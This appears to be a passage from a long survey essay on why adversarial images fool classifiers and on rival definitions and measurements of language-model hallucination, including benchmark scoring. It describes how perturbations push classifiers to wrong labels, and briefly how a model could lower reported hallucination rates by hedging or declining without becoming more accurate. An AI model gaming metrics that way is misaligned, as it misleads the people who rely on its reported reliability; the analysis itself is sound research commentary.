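A program that misjudges whether a number is prime has made an error whatever anyone thinks, but the right label for a photograph can depend on human judgment. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues pointed out that a perturbed picture probably no longer corresponds to any ordinary scene in front of a camera, so it is difficult to say what real object it shows. They instead used the label that people had given the original. The ground truth for the skiers is also a human judgment. A classifier whose output differs from it may be malfunctioning, or it may be responding to something in the picture that people cannot see.

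### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence for patterns that people cannot see. Two of the researchers, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, had also worked on the attack against Google's classifier.

They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and then chose a target class for each training picture. In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so every dog became a "frog". They altered each picture in 100 small steps to make the classifier give it the target label, and stored it under that label. The total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes, could not exceed 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, that is just over 2 per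 value on a scale from 0 to 255. To a person, the results looked like normal pictures with wrong labels.

They then trained a new classifier from scratch on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine animal classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
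|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the more striking result, because a model that had learned from what people can see in those pictures would call real dogs frogs. The new classifier gave the correct answer for 43.7% of test pictures and this kind of shifted answer for 16.2%. Ilyas and colleagues also built the collection using a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. A new classifier trained on that collection gave the correct answer for 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted answer for 65.5%. Evidently, the small changes carried information about the target class when they were aimed at an ordinary classifier, but not when they were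 aimed at the robust one.

### How a pattern can be useful and fragile

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

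E[ smallest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Invented numbers show why training would favour such a feature. Suppose a measure of visible shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A faint texture averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The texture separates the classes better, since each average lies five standard deviations from the midpoint, against two for shape. If the two measures are independent and bell-shaped, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance:

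score = 4 × shape + 250 × texture.

A typical dog scores 4 + 25 = 29. An attacker who lowers the texture by 0.12 subtracts 30 from the score, leaving −1, which means "cat". The texture has gone from 0.1 to −0.02, so it now indicates the wrong animal. Reversing the shape instead would require a change of more than 1.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped data of this kind with a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction. It becomes more vulnerable as the measure of distance implied by the data diverges from the one used to limit the attacker.

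They also tried removing the fragile features. For each training picture, they adjusted an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way, then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. A classifier trained normally on the adjusted pictures had 85.4% accuracy, and 48.2% robust accuracy against total changes of up to 0.25. At that limit, ordinary training on the original pictures gave 4.49% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 82.48%. The training data therefore account for much of the fragility, but not all of it.

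The same idea could explain transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool others. Models trained separately on similar data would pick up similar fragile features. Among five network designs, attacks on the original network most often fooled the ones that learned most from the mislabeled pictures.

### From useful patterns to "no mistake"

The case that a fooled classifier has made no mistake can be set out in five steps:

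1. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels of new pictures, whether or not people can see it.
2. Standard image collections contain patterns that predict labels well but that small changes can reverse.
3. Standard attacks work by reversing those patterns.
4. So a fooled classifier is responding to evidence that is reliable on ordinary pictures.
5. A classifier that follows reliable evidence has not made a mistake, and its answer counts as wrong only because people chose which evidence should matter.

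Ilyas and colleagues argue for the first four steps and come close to the fifth when they describe adversarial examples as "a fundamentally human phenomenon". Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that the work revealed "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models." Wired's 2019 line about seeing something that people don't expresses the same idea for a general audience.

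The last step of the argument is the weakest. A bank clerk who accepts a well-forged signature has relied on normally sound evidence but has still paid the wrong person. An attacker who adds a dog-like texture to a photograph of skiers forges evidence in much the same way. The classifier's answer of "dog" may be understandable given its training, but it is still wrong because the photograph doesn't show a dog.

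### The replies in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments with no failed attempts, although two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were initially sceptical. The disagreement was about how to interpret the results.

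Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the alterations had added faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a linear model on the mislabeled pictures, using only features he could prove were robust. The model scored 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 pictures when trained with random targets, so some robust features had leaked in, but only 6.81%, below chance, when trained with next-class targets. He concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the next-class result.

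Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the pictures don't need to be altered. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the 50,000 training pictures, and threw away every picture it labeled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 pictures, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In his view, both experiments are forms of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels came from a trained model, so they carried information about what that model had learned. The original team, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this restated their own hypothesis, since a new model could not learn anything useful from features that were useless on real pictures.

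Of the comments on the thesis, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) did the most to limit it. Nakkiran searched for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the original label. These attacks fooled their target at least 98.6% of the time but almost never worked on a freshly trained network. Transfer fell from 52.1% to 0.8% under one measure of distance and from 82.5% to 1.7% under another. When he repeated the next-class experiment with these pictures, the new classifier scored under 3% on correct labels and over 70% on shifted ones, so it had learned nothing about the target classes from the changes. Step 3 of the argument therefore holds for the usual attacks, but not for every attack.

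Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They wrote that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, only that fixing bugs would not remove the problem while models still learned fragile features. They added that their next-class classifier had relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible ones. Nakkiran's replication with standard attacks suggests that this result is less general. When he capped how much any pixel could change, 40.4% of the answers followed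 the visible shapes and only 23.7% were correct.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks raised a different objection. They saw the paper's hypothesis as a special case of what researchers who study changing data already accepted, that models rely on superficial statistics and fail when those statistics change. They cited a model trained and tested on pictures filtered to leave only their finest detail. The pictures look plain grey to people, yet the model classified half of them correctly across ImageNet's thousand categories. They also warned that adversarial training can swap one superficial cue for another. In one test, it cut accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are only a small part of the problem.

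This objection affects whether "mistake" is the right word, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. A pattern can predict "dog" throughout that collection because of how people photographed or compressed the images, even if it has nothing to do with dogs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust feature. Some respond to small patterns closely tied to visible ones, as a fragment of fur texture might be, so they give a classifier information about dogs that people overlook. Others respond to accidents of the dataset, and a classifier that relies on them has learned about the dataset rather than about dogs.

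### Buckner's artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these patterns may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world, rather than random noise or patterns inherent in the data. The Doppler effect is an example. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and a naive listener could conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use the shift to measure the train's speed.

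His closest parallel is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot reliably indicates where the jump is but not how high the signal is, so whether to call it an error depends on which of the two someone wants to know.

Buckner thought the patterns found by Ilyas and colleagues might be artefacts, or might be real patterns beyond human perception, like the plumage colours that birds can see and people cannot. To tell these apart, he proposed training many kinds of model on the same data, because a pattern that all of them pick up is less likely to be a product of one method. He also wanted a classification of non-robust features, and took a first step towards one from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019).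 One of Goh's examples is a sound feature contaminated with a useless, fragile one. Buckner would treat the contaminated feature as an unwanted artefact, because a model could use the sound part alone without losing anything.

Transfer between models is weak evidence against the artefact reading. The networks in the transfer experiment had different designs, but all were image networks trained by similar methods, so they could share an artefact.

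### Showing the pictures to people

If human judgement supplies the ground truth, it matters whether the same alterations also fool people. Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people. They built perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the eye's blur, because they expected such changes to be more likely to fool people too. Each colour value could change by up to 32 out of 255, somewhat more than LabSix had allowed. A picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the viewer pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

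In one condition, viewers had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for an airplane altered toward "dog". People chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes). In another condition, the right answer was available, and people made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. They also made more mistakes on altered pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the effect wasn't just a loss of image quality, although this difference was marginal for spiders and snakes. People with unlimited time still gave the original label, which is why Elsayed and colleagues count the hurried answers as errors. They describe the effect as "a new class of illusions" shared by people and machines.

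Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that far smaller changes also influence human choices. A talk on the work, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, reports a bias of 2 to 3% for a perturbation of size 2, rising with larger perturbations. The researchers attribute the bias to statistical regularities in natural images that affect both people and networks. This gives some support to the idea that the alterations contain real information about the target, but a bias of that size is a much weaker effect than seeing a dog in the image.

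In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people no time limit and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them to guess the machine's answer. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose among all 48 labels, 88% of participants did better than chance.

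That last figure is weaker than it sounds, because a participant could count as better than chance by matching the network on 2 pictures out of 48, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers noted in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They recalculated the average agreement as about 10%, against 2% for guessing. For altered handwritten digits, which are closer to the skiers than abstract patterns are, agreement was 16%, against 11% for guessing. They then ran their own test with harder alternatives. For a glowing orange curve that a network had called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5%, against 25% for guessing, while the network had been over 99% confident. People seem to have been matching colours and outlines to whatever labels were available.

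Zhou and Firestone's interpretation may hold up better than their percentages. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and people have separate concepts for the two. A classifier has to output a label from its list and has no way to indicate that a picture only resembles something. They offer this as an alternative to the usual comparison with optical illusions.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

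Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in its internal space, so raising one feature slightly raises the readings of others. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 to the dog reading without putting anything dog-like into the picture. This would explain why perturbations look like noise. The paper presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause but leaves open whether it is the main one.

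*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. It also reports that correlations in the training images constrain how features overlap, and that these overlaps determine which attacks work. Models trained on similar data would then have similar weak points, so the account given by Ilyas and colleagues is no longer the only one that can explain why attacks transfer between models.

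Two papers from 2026 try to combine the explanations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of model weights. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. He found that the dropped features had interfered with others more than the kept ones had. If he is right, fragile patterns and internal interference are parts of one process, and both could contribute to a single wrong label.

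### "Error", "illusion" and "hallucination"

"Error" is an accurate word under all of these explanations. An image classifier's job is to give the labels that people would give, and "dog" for a picture of skiers fails at that job whatever the cause. The explanations differ on where the fault lies. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, engineers asked for accuracy on a dataset and got it, so the fault is largely in what they asked for. In the kind of error Nakkiran describes, the fault is in one trained network, and another network trained on the same data would probably not repeat it.

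"Illusion" suits cases in which a picture with no dog in it contains a real pattern that normally goes with dogs. It also suits artefacts, and Buckner lists perceptual illusions among his examples of them. But Zhou and Firestone's objection is fair. A person under an illusion takes one thing for another, whereas a classifier that must pick a label may only be giving the nearest match.

A hallucination in the clinical sense occurs without the appropriate stimulus, so the word is wrong when the picture contains hidden dog patterns. It fits better if interference between unrelated features produced the "dog" label, because then nothing in the picture corresponds to a dog. Even then, the attacker's changes caused the label, and the same classifier labeled the untouched photograph correctly.

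Nobody has established which explanation applies to the skiers. LabSix's method worked much like a standard attack and started from a photograph of a real dog. Both facts make it likely that some dog-related pattern remained in the final picture, which favours calling the error an "illusion" rather than a "hallucination".

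## What counts as a hallucination in a language model

A sentence from a language model can be checked against a document the user supplied, the text in the model's training data, or the current facts. Researchers have based definitions of hallucination on each of these standards, so a sentence can count as a hallucination under one definition but not another. Photographs raise this problem less often, because people can usually settle what a photograph shows by looking at it.

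### Sentences the document does not support

A summary can always be checked against its source document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if any span of words in it lacks support in the document, even if those words are true. They allow paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the document.

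"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" sorts hallucinations by where their material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source document, and an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. In one example, a BBC article described how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A summarising program called his Labour rival "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because it combines terms from the article into something the article does not confirm. Another program dated the election to 2016. The article gives no year, so "2016" is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it is correct.

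Maynez and colleagues had three people judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Four programs wrote some of the summaries, and BBC journalists wrote the rest. All three judges found a hallucination in between 73.1% and 79.3% of each program's summaries, and in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, a higher rate than the best program's. The journalists' sentences had originally introduced the articles, and often gave facts that the rest of the text did not repeat.

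The judges then checked whether the programs' hallucinated summaries were true, using Wikipedia and Google if necessary. For the best program, 26.9% of summaries were faithful to the article and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Its failure rate is therefore 73.1% if true additions count as failures and 65.3% if they don't. Maynez and colleagues argued that a true addition is acceptable if it makes the summary better. Few additions met this standard, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

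Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended the idea to translation, dialogue, question answering and descriptions of data tables. They define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. If an article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence in the summary about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, is an extrinsic hallucination.

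Ji and colleagues credit this distinction to earlier work, but their version differs slightly. Maynez and colleagues classed the phrase about Sadiq Khan as intrinsic because its words came from the article. The phrase is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' wording because the article does not rule out that Khan had once been mayor.

The "source" also varies by task. It is the original text in summarisation, a table in data description, and the earlier conversation or a set of background facts in dialogue. In question answering, Ji and colleagues found that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which removes the difference between an unfaithful answer and a false one. Taking the source literally also has the odd result that accurate output can be a hallucination. Ji and colleagues count a real person's email address recited from training data as one, because the address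 is not in the source.

### Errors of fact and errors of faithfulness

Chatbot users often ask a question without supplying any document. Steven Schwartz gave ChatGPT no text that the *Varghese* decision could have misrepresented. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed their scheme for this kind of use. A factuality error conflicts with real-world facts or makes a claim that nobody can verify. A faithfulness error departs from the user's instruction, from the context supplied, or from the model's own reasoning. Their examples show how much this covers:

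| Class | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Factuality | Fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction |
| Faithfulness | Instruction | The user asks for a Spanish translation of a question, and the model answers the question |
| Faithfulness | Context | The supplied text puts the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region, and the summary puts it in mountains |
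| Faithfulness | Logic | The model reaches 2*x* = 8 and concludes that *x* = 3 |

*Varghese* is a fabrication under this scheme. So is the Parisian tiger, and the two are recognisably the same sort of thing. The translation example is different, because the model's reply, that the capital of France is Paris, is true and would be a good answer to another request. The last example is ordinary bad arithmetic. (In discussing it, the survey misprints the model's answer as *x* = 4, which is correct, and still calls it inconsistent.)

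The two classes are still used, but they have not replaced the older pair. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) presents both pairs and describes their overlap as a sign that researchers are still working out the categories.

### Training data as the standard

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the 2022 survey, argue that Huang and colleagues merged two separate problems, factuality and hallucination. In their view, factuality concerns the state of the world, which a model may have had no means of knowing, while hallucination concerns the training data and user input it did have access to. They partly revise their own earlier scheme, keeping "intrinsic" for output inconsistent with the input but redefining "extrinsic" as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports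 nor refutes.

An example about the Olympics shows the difference between a hallucination and a false answer. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and in December 2024 a user asks where the most recent Summer Games were held. If the model says Tokyo, it is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but the answer agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination. Now suppose the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model says Paris, the answer is true of the real Games but is still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

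The *HalluLens* definition also excludes popular myths, because Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Huang and colleagues use the claim that Edison invented the light bulb as an example of a hallucination, and attribute it to how often that misconception appears in training text. Under the *HalluLens* definition, the claim would not be a hallucination, because the training data supports it.

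*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a correct claim as a hallucination if no training example supports it. Read literally, the paper's formula checks the claim against one example at a time, so a sound conclusion that a model drew from two examples together would also count as a hallucination.

Testers cannot easily search everything a model has read, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most leading models trained on it. To test models on things they have not read about, they make up names of animals, medicines and businesses, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and check whether a model describes them anyway. Other researchers have taken up this approach. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses "extrinsic" in the *HalluLens* sense, which is one of at least three published meanings of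 the word.

### A definition that leaves the standard open

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026, first released in December 2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues try to end the dispute by making testers state the standard they judge outputs by. They begin with a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is true of the world, so specialists in summarisation and in question answering would probably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

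Their definition is inaccurate internal world modelling that the user can observe in the output. It has four formal parts:

- The reference world *W* = (*S*, *H*, *R*) is what the tester takes as true. *S* is the set of possible states, *H* the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier messages, and *R* the rules for which combinations may occur.
- The view *V* is the part of that world that the model can observe.
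- The conflict policy *P* determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function *T* marks each claim *c*, for a given input *x*, as true, false or unknown.

If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims that an output *y* makes, then

*y* hallucinates if and only if some *c* in *C*(*y*) has *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

The reply to the Holmes question is a hallucination if the policy gives the passage priority over the real world, but not if it gives the real world priority. A single output can also contain both false claims and claims whose truth is unknown. For example, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and the model has retrieved a document that identifies Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. The claim about the capital is false, which makes the output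 a hallucination. The truth of the population claim is unknown, so that claim alone would not have made the output a hallucination.

The definition also applies to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. For example, an agent might be told to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it reports clicking "Submit", it is hallucinating, because it has asserted that a nonexistent button is there. But if it describes the page correctly and then clicks "Cancel", it has made a planning error.

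Liu and colleagues exclude planning errors from hallucination. They also exclude incentive or reward errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has been trained to sound sure. They mention adversarial perturbations as one source of errors that need not be hallucinations, which would seem to exclude the example of the dog among the skiers.

The formula does not support all of these exclusions, because it depends only on whether a claim is false. A bluff and an honest mistake both contain a false claim, so both count as hallucinations. To exclude the bluff, a tester would need evidence about the inside of the model, which the formula doesn't use. Adversarial errors also count. If an attacker alters a picture so that a language model with image input describes a dog that isn't there, the description is false in the reference world, whatever caused it.

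A second difficulty is that what counts as a hallucination depends heavily on the tester's choices. Liu and colleagues accept that open-ended questions have no complete reference world and that conflict policies can be subjective. They recommend a limited reference with a fixed date, such as one particular copy of Wikipedia, and reply that existing tests already make these choices without stating them. The history of "extrinsic" supports this reply. Adam Kalai and colleagues, among others, explain hallucination by training that rewards guessing. Liu and colleagues respond that an agent that fails to detect a button can avoid a false statement by admitting its uncertainty, but it still can't finish the task.

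### HalluWorld

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition in a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Software has a full record of the reference world, so it can mark every answer. The benchmark has three settings. The first is a grid game with rooms, fires and floods, and has 839 questions over 33 levels. The second asks seven kinds of question about chess, each on 50 positions. The third has 529 questions about records of software work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands.

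The questions test different skills, from reading off what is on display to recognising that the evidence does not settle the answer. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had the lowest overall rate in all three settings when it could reason at medium length before answering:

| Share of answers marked as hallucinations | Grid game | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what is shown | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
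| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Combining several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Recognising that the answer is unknown | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

The model's weaknesses vary with the setting. It almost never invented an answer to an undecidable question in the grid game, but it got nearly a quarter of such questions wrong in the terminal, where the records run to tens of thousands of characters. Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucinations arise from several distinct failures.

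Longer reasoning had mixed effects. Without it, GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of the chess questions wrong. With it, the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about cause and effect in the grid game. Opus 4.6 also did worse on one level when the game included a written notice board, hallucinating on 42.0% of questions with the board and 28.4% without it, although the board was accurate.

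The scoring is broader than the definition. In the terminal setting, the hallucination rate is 100% minus accuracy, so every wrong answer counts, including one caused by a slip in a long chain of reasoning. The questions with no determinable answer also fit the definition poorly, because a claim of unknown truth is not a hallucination under the formula. They fit only if a definite answer implies the false claim that the evidence settles the matter.

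### Five outputs under six definitions

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) restrict the term "hallucination" to incorrect answers that a model gives confidently.

The five test outputs are these:

1. **An invented citation.** A lawyer asks for precedents, and the model makes up *Varghese*.
2. **A true sentence missing from the source.** A summary of the article about Goldsmith adds that the election was in 2016.
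3. **An arithmetic slip.** Solving 2*x* + 3 = 11, the model gets to 2*x* = 8 and then writes *x* = 3.
4. **An outdated fact.** In December 2024, a model with older training data names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics.
5. **"I don't know."** The model gives this reply to a factual question that has an answer.

| Definition | Invented citation | True but not in source | Arithmetic slip | Outdated fact | "I don't know" |
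|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Not covered | Yes, extrinsic | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ji and colleagues | Yes | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, factuality | Probably, faithfulness | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, factuality | No |
| Bang and colleagues | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Probably, intrinsic | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Depends on the rules | Yes | Depends on the reference date | No |
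| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these verdicts come from the researchers' own examples: "2016" for Maynez and colleagues, the arithmetic slip for Huang and colleagues, the outdated fact for Bang and colleagues, and "I don't know" for Kim and colleagues. Most of the others apply the published wording to a new case. "Not covered" means there is no document to compare with the output. In the row for Ji and colleagues, the equation counts as the source for the arithmetic, and present-day world knowledge counts as the source for the citation and the Olympics.

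The definitions differ most on the true sentence. Maynez and colleagues would call it extrinsic because it adds material, while Bang and colleagues would call it intrinsic because they use that word for any content the input does not support. Huang and colleagues do not discuss true additions directly, but they object to a summary that calls a scientist named Dr. Kim South Korean when the article gives no nationality, and that guess could be right.

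Liu and colleagues give a summarisation example that treats the source article as a complete description of events. If "complete" means that anything missing from the article is false, then "2016", which the article doesn't mention, is a hallucination. Otherwise, its truth is unknown and it doesn't count as one. They present their framework as covering the earlier definitions, but it covers extrinsic hallucinations in summaries only if the tester treats anything missing from the article as false, which is a rather unnatural reading of "complete".

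The outdated fact matters more in practice, because the remedies differ. Bang and colleagues point out that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is uncertain, which adds nothing to its knowledge. Correcting outdated knowledge requires new information, for example from a search tool. A model with no sign that its information is old will not decline to answer.

A broad definition of "hallucination" covers both the arithmetic slip and *Varghese*, which have little in common except that both are wrong and both read smoothly. The word then means roughly what "error" means, and someone who learns that a model hallucinated still doesn't know whether to check its sources or its arithmetic.

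### Whether a hallucination has to be confident

Maynez and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, and Bang and colleagues do not mention confidence in their definitions. A hedged claim can therefore still be a hallucination, such as "perhaps in 2016" in a summary of an article that does not support that date for an election. Ji and colleagues remark that hallucinated text tends to sound natural, but their definition also includes nonsensical text, which usually doesn't. Huang and colleagues describe hallucinations as plausible but do not require plausibility for any of their types.

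Other definitions include confidence, as Meta's did in its 2021 warning about BlenderBot 2. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe models that state incorrect "facts" with high confidence. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it this way. They argue for requiring confidence on grounds of safety, because a wrong answer with no sign of doubt gives the reader no reason to check it. They count an answer as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, whatever probabilities the model computed. A wrong answer that begins "I am not sure but maybe" is therefore not a hallucination by their definition.

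Liu and colleagues take a middle position on hedged claims. They exclude "X is likely true" from their framework because no particular fact would make it false, but they would assess "X is 70% likely to be true" as a claim about a probability.

The requirement captures the danger in *Mata*, where ChatGPT's reply to Schwartz confidently stated that *Varghese* did "indeed exist". But a developer could also lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to hedge every sentence, without making any answer more accurate. Hedging would not lower the rate under the summarisation definition.

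### One set of answers, several rates

Outright refusals affect published figures similarly. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It is a set of difficult factual questions that a model must answer from memory or decline. Its accuracy score is the percentage of correct answers. Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so a wrong answer lowers the index while declining leaves it unchanged. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

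In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20. The model therefore answered about 57 − 20 = 37% of the questions wrongly and declined the remaining 6%. Its hallucination rate is 37 ÷ (37 + 6), or 86%, as CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* reports. Bang and colleagues would divide by attempted answers instead, which gives 37 ÷ (57 + 37), or 39%.

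The same calculation works for Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the latest table from Artificial Analysis with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 37% | 12% |
| questions the model attempted | 39% | 13% |
| questions it did not answer correctly | 86% | 57% |

By the first two measures, Fable 5.2 gives about a third as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5. The third measure divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. Fable 5.2 has far fewer of those questions too, so the gap looks much smaller.

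GPT-5.5's hallucination rates were between 0.3% and 5.9% in *HalluWorld*, compared with 86% in AA-Omniscience. The reasoning settings were different, but the gap is probably mainly because *HalluWorld* gives the model most of the necessary evidence, while AA-Omniscience gives it none. A company could truthfully advertise this model's hallucination rate as 0.3% or 86%, depending on the benchmark.

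The choice of measure also changes the ranking. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index and Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy. A model can reach 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it answers few correctly.

Bang and colleagues had found a milder version of this trade-off among models from 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the test, was wrong on 27% of the Wikipedia-based questions it attempted, against 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Llama declined 57% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so GPT-4o answered more of the full set correctly, 53% against 32%. For a lawyer like Schwartz, who will act on whatever answer he gets, the error rate among attempted answers is probably the most useful figure, since a refusal would only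 have meant doing the research in a law library.

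## What counts as a confabulation

Definitions of "confabulation" in AI differ even more than definitions of "hallucination". A US government agency uses the word for nearly all kinds of language-model errors. Two research papers each use it for only one kind, and one paper often excludes errors that the other includes. All three sources borrow the word from medicine.

### Patients who confabulate

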